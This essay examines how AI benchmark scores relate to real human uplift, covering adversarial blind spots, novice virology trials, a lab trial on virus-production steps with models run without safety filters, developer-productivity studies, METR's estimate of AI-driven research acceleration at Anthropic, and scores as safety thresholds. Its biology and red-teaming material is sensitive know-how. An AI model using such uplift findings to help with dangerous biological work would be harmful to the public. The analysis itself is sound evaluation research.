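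The comparison with people may be unfair, because nobody has trained a program on millions of games against a copy of a human champion that never learns from defeat. Such a program might find human blind spots too, so KataGo's weakness doesn't show that people are more reliable in general. The weakness still matters, because anyone can keep a copy of a program and practise against it, while a champion who falls for a trick once can avoid it in the next game.

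Ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the problem. Suppose a program's blind spot comes up in one normal game in a million. A test of 10,000 normal games has about a 1% chance of including such a game, but an opponent who knows about the blind spot can exploit it in nearly every game. The confidence limits for near-perfect scores apply only when future tasks resemble the ones in the test, so they don't cover games against such an opponent.

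Someone who wants to hide a payment has a reason to look for an accounting model's blind spots. Before trusting a model with its books, a company could pay a few accountants to spend a week trying to get false invoices past it. It could then report their success rate alongside the model's average score.

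## What a superhuman score says about uplift

A model that beats every pharmacist on a test of drug combinations may do little to make pharmacists better at their jobs. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it, so measuring it requires results for people working alone and for people working with AI. A benchmark measures only the AI working alone. A human baseline adds a score for people working alone, but those people are usually experts, who may not be the people who will use the model.

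The same benchmark score can lead to different amounts of uplift, depending on how people use the model. Suppose the twelve pharmacists who averaged 71 take a similar test with help from the model that scored 91. If they distrust the model and mostly keep their own answers, they might average 73, an uplift of two points. If they copy all its answers, they get 91. If they can spot some of its mistakes, they might reach 95.

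The people working without the AI should have whatever they would normally use. A pharmacist with no reference books would do better with almost any source of information, so a trial that took the books away would exaggerate what the AI adds.

### From a high score to a capable user

To get from "the model beats experts on the test" to "the model makes its users more capable", an evaluator needs three premises:

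- The test covers the hard steps of the work.
- Users can get the right answers out of the model, recognise them and apply them.
- No other step stops the users anyway.

A model can greatly improve a beginner's chance at one step of a project and still leave them unlikely to finish it. Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed. A beginner has a 30% chance at each of four steps and a 20% chance at the fifth, which is the one the benchmark covers. Their chance of finishing is 0.3⁴ × 0.2, or 0.16%. If a model raises their chance at the fifth step to 90%, their chance of finishing becomes 4.5 times as high, but it is still only 0.73%.

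For someone with a 90% chance at each of the other four steps, the same help raises the chance of finishing from 13% to 59%. That is again a 4.5-fold increase, but the gain is 46 percentage points instead of about half a point. A model that is excellent at one step therefore helps most when the user can already do the other steps.

Whether the ratio or the gain matters more depends on who is using the result. A company with one beginner and one project would hardly notice a rise in the success rate from 0.16% to 0.73%, but a government worried about 10,000 people attempting something dangerous would expect about 73 successes instead of 16.

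The calculation assumes that people get one try at each step and that success at one step is independent of success at the others. In practice, people can often repeat a failed step, and someone who is good at one step is usually better at the others. Both make finishing more likely. The AI may also help a little with the other four steps. If it raised the success rate at each of them from 30% to 40%, the chance of finishing would rise from 0.73% to 2.3%. An evaluator therefore needs to measure every step, including those that are hard to turn into a test.

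### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Researchers in biology have measured how much models of about the same generation help people both on written tests and in a laboratory, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Its main result, cited in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), is that the leading model of the time outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialties.

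Zhang and colleagues then measured uplift on that test and seven others. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy worked on the written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds, did the coding tasks, usually one each. Everyone could search the internet. On the virology test, the novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

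On a related test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% alone and 41.3% with AI, while the models alone averaged 41.1%. The uplift was therefore about 31 points, but the novices added almost nothing to the models' average score. Experts scored 31.0%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time.

Across all the tests, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or about 3.4 times. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

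The novices often failed to use the models' full capability. On two tests, they scored 25.3% and 42.2% with AI, while the best model alone scored 49.2% and 60.5%. Humanity's Last Exam seemed to be an exception, since novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of its questions posted online, so this result is weak evidence that people improved on the model.

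On one long design task, AI gave novices no measurable uplift: they scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues think this is because all of them had received the published paper behind the task, so they only had to read the right source, not find it. If so, much of what AI contributes on other tasks may be finding the right source. This explanation is uncertain because the human participants' instructions also accidentally left out a required section.

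All of this work took place on computers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

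The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). So few successes are weak evidence either way. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

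The smaller steps are more informative. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, and the group with AI finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added an analysis pooling all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

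Odds allow a fairer comparison of the two studies than ratios of success rates, because a success rate of 55% can't double. With AI, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high in the cell task, the best laboratory result, and 4.16 times as high on the computer tests. The participants and tasks also differed, but we would expect such a gap if the computer tests missed some of the hard steps.

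The trial's records suggest what those steps were. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show the hand movements. In the task with the most sequence analysis, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a picture. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed with the cells. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

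None of this sets an upper limit on what AI can add today. The models are more than a year old, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. But the trial left out obtaining materials and combining the tasks into one project, so even the people who finished would have had more steps to complete.

### Physicians and programmers

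Experts can fail to benefit from a strong model too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial from 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their normal resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

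GPT-4 is obsolete and physicians now have far more practice with AI, so the two-point uplift can't be used to estimate uplift today. The trial is still a clear example of people not using a better answer that was available to them. GPT-4's score when working alone may be slightly inflated, because the researchers wrote the prompts for those runs themselves.

METR's 2025 trial of software developers is the best-known case of AI apparently slowing people down. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. A later reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimates an average slowdown of 10–20%, but because the effect varied so much, it gives only a 66–79%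 probability that there was a slowdown.

By early 2026, AI had probably begun to speed developers up. METR (2026) estimated that the original developers who returned for a later study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR believes that AI sped these developers up and that the study underestimates how much.

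A trial of uplift needs people who will work without AI, and they become harder to find as AI becomes more useful. Developers who rely on AI may refuse to take part, or may hold back the tasks they least want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps three of the AI-friendly tasks out of the study, the measured saving is only 14%.

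Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions, which were badly wrong in the 2025 trial. Respondents to a survey METR published in May (METR, 2026) thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable at the median, and made them three times as fast. Speed can rise more than value because someone who writes ten reports instead of three may have added seven that nobody needed. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

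### When the model needs no help

Uplift is hard to interpret when a model does a task perfectly by itself. Barton writes that Mercor designed its study of accountants to measure how much AI helps them, but the models' perfect scores left "no room to measure uplift". Mercor could still have given the accountants a model and measured the rise in their scores from 37%. But a score of 100% would have shown only that they submitted the model's table, and any lower score would have meant that they had made it worse.

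A study could measure time instead. Suppose an accountant takes 90 minutes to do a task alone and a model takes ten. If the accountant then spends 40 minutes checking the model's result, the work takes 50 minutes, which is 1.8 times as fast. If the company trusts the result without a check, the work gets done nine times as fast and takes none of the accountant's time. The gain depends mainly on how much checking the company wants, which can't be determined from a score on the task.

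For such tasks, the practical question is what the AI can be left to do unaided and what happens when it fails. Barton suggests that benchmarks should cover work that used to be impossible or too expensive for people. That would leave room to measure differences between strong models, but it would make uplift even harder to define, because there would be no result for people working alone. It also wouldn't explain why AI seems to have added little so far to measured US productivity growth, as Barton notes. This may be partly because the remaining steps of a job still take people as long as before.

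### The pace of research at Anthropic

Evaluators don't need people who work without AI if they can compare an organisation with its own past. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made this comparison for AI research. If AI helps researchers build better models, the company's models should improve faster than they did before AI could contribute much. The comparison measures progress directly and requires no human baseline for any task.

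*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

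A before-and-after comparison can't by itself show that AI caused the change. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, progress without AI's help would still be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other changes probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

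The measure also depends on the benchmarks behind it. A doubling of the rate is meaningful only if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at both ends of the scale, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

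Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down, which Anthropic said could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

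METR took no payment and disclosed the redactions, so its judgment is more credible than an ordinary company statement. But it depends on developers for access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect that access. A reader should give the published estimate moderate weight and treat the hidden evidence as expert testimony.

How fast a company progresses also differs greatly from how much AI helps each researcher. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace takes far more than doubling researchers' labour. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If each provided half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

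Developing better methods takes both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, or perhaps ten once researchers have used up the easier ideas. The answer depends heavily on these assumptions, since if labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, tripling progress would take only 5.2 times the labour.

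Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a claim of fourfold productivity should mean Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having employees who did everything four times as fast without it, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely for the models in question.

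These figures all describe AI's contribution at the same company, but they answer different questions:

| What the figure describes | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day | 8 times | Anthropic's own count |
| Researchers' effective output | More than 2 times | Kwa's inference from the code |
| Labour needed to double progress | About 10 times | Cotra's economic model |
| Pace of improvement on benchmarks | 1.9 times | METR's analysis of internal scores |

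A headline that calls any of them "AI uplift" without saying which could be wrong by a factor of five.

Other developers describe smaller or less certain effects. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but predicts that overall progress will grow more slowly than those counts because research has many bottlenecks. The companies may differ in how much AI helps them, or only in how they measure that help.

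### Benchmark horizons and company records

Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company data tests the premise that benchmarks cover the hard steps of real work. Naam estimates from benchmarks that the strongest models in September 2026 had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon inside Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The earlier ratios of 33 and 41 are smaller because they compare each company's own model with that model's benchmark estimate.

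Agents that can do hours of work can still have an 80% horizon of only twelve minutes, because the horizon measures reliability and a few weak areas can lower it sharply. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents working without help complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve inference (running a trained model).

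Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection that Naam discusses. Test builders try to remove such tasks, but company records may include requests that were contradictory or lacked a necessary file. If 15% of the recorded tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On METR's curve with a β of 1, that alone would cut the 80% horizon to a quarter of its value. A 33-fold gap would shrink to about eightfold, but it would not disappear.

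Naam also considers the objections that the index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies with published data. Neither seems likely to explain the whole gap. The evidence is fairly strong that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can reliably do alone in ordinary company work, though by how much is very uncertain.

This is consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic, because AI can speed people up without being reliable. Suppose an agent completes 46% of three-hour tasks, and a researcher needs 15 minutes to tell whether it succeeded. Trying the agent first saves an average of 83 minutes of work per task and adds 15 minutes of checking, for a net saving of 68 minutes. The saving disappears if the researcher can't recognise a failure, or if a missed failure ruins a week of later work.

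### Scores as safety thresholds

Developers also use capability tests to decide when a model needs stricter safeguards, so the gap between a score and uplift matters in practice. The case for acting on a high score is that developers lose a reason for reassurance. A model that couldn't answer questions about laboratory problems was unlikely to be much help to someone with dangerous plans, but developers can't assume the same of one that outscores specialists.

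A made-up example shows that a score below the experts is stronger evidence about risk than a score above them. Suppose that 20% of new models would add serious risk, and that 95% of these and 60% of the harmless ones score above the experts. A model then has a 3% chance of being dangerous if it scores below the experts and a 28% chance if it scores above them. A model that scores above them is still probably harmless, but 28% may be more than enough to justify precautions if the harm would be grave and the precautions are easy to take.

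Waiting for a trial before adding safeguards also carries risks. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A developer that waited for such a result would have left several models without safeguards.

Critics can fairly reply that a high score doesn't measure the added risk. It leaves out the other steps, and it doesn't compare the model with the internet or with models already available. Strict safeguards also get in the way of students and researchers with legitimate questions. Once every new model outscores the experts, developers can no longer use the test to decide which model needs the strictest protection. In the example, if all models passed, the developer's estimate of the chance that each is dangerous would stay at 20%, as it was before the test.

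Both arguments can be right, because deciding on a precaution and estimating a risk require different amounts of evidence. The mistake is to present a reason for precaution as an estimate of risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) avoids this by stating that the Virology Capabilities Test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The report also used only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that have no images, and it warns readers not to treat its result as a score on the full test.

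Frameworks differ in what other evidence they consider alongside such scores. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic ran its own trials with novices before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and that the uplift it found contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards. Earlier trials of this kind often had eight to ten participants, so they could detect only large effects. Google assesses threats, capability thresholds and outside tests in its safety report, and lists fixed question sets as additional evidence.

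For AI research, Anthropic's policy uses the observed pace of progress instead of a test score. The threshold is met when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. This comes closer to measuring uplift, but it depends on an estimate with a wide margin of error. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version expressed less certainty, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra reads METR's later assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

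When the answer is this close to the threshold, preparing for both possibilities is more useful than arguing about which side it falls on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger.

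Developers that run out of difficult tests may ask their staff instead, which is a poor substitute. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a complaint about a developer whose tests of AI research ability were nearly all saturated, leaving very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration. Wunan doubts, however, that the staff's own estimates of uplift are accurate. In May, METR (2026) similarly found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

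A developer could instead respond to a high score with temporary safeguards and a trial at the same time. The trial would compare people who have the new model with people who have the internet and older models, and record how far each group gets at every step. If the new model helps people complete a step that used to stop them, the safeguards should stay. If the trial is large enough to rule out a worrying effect, the developer can relax the safeguards and repeat the trial when a much stronger model arrives.
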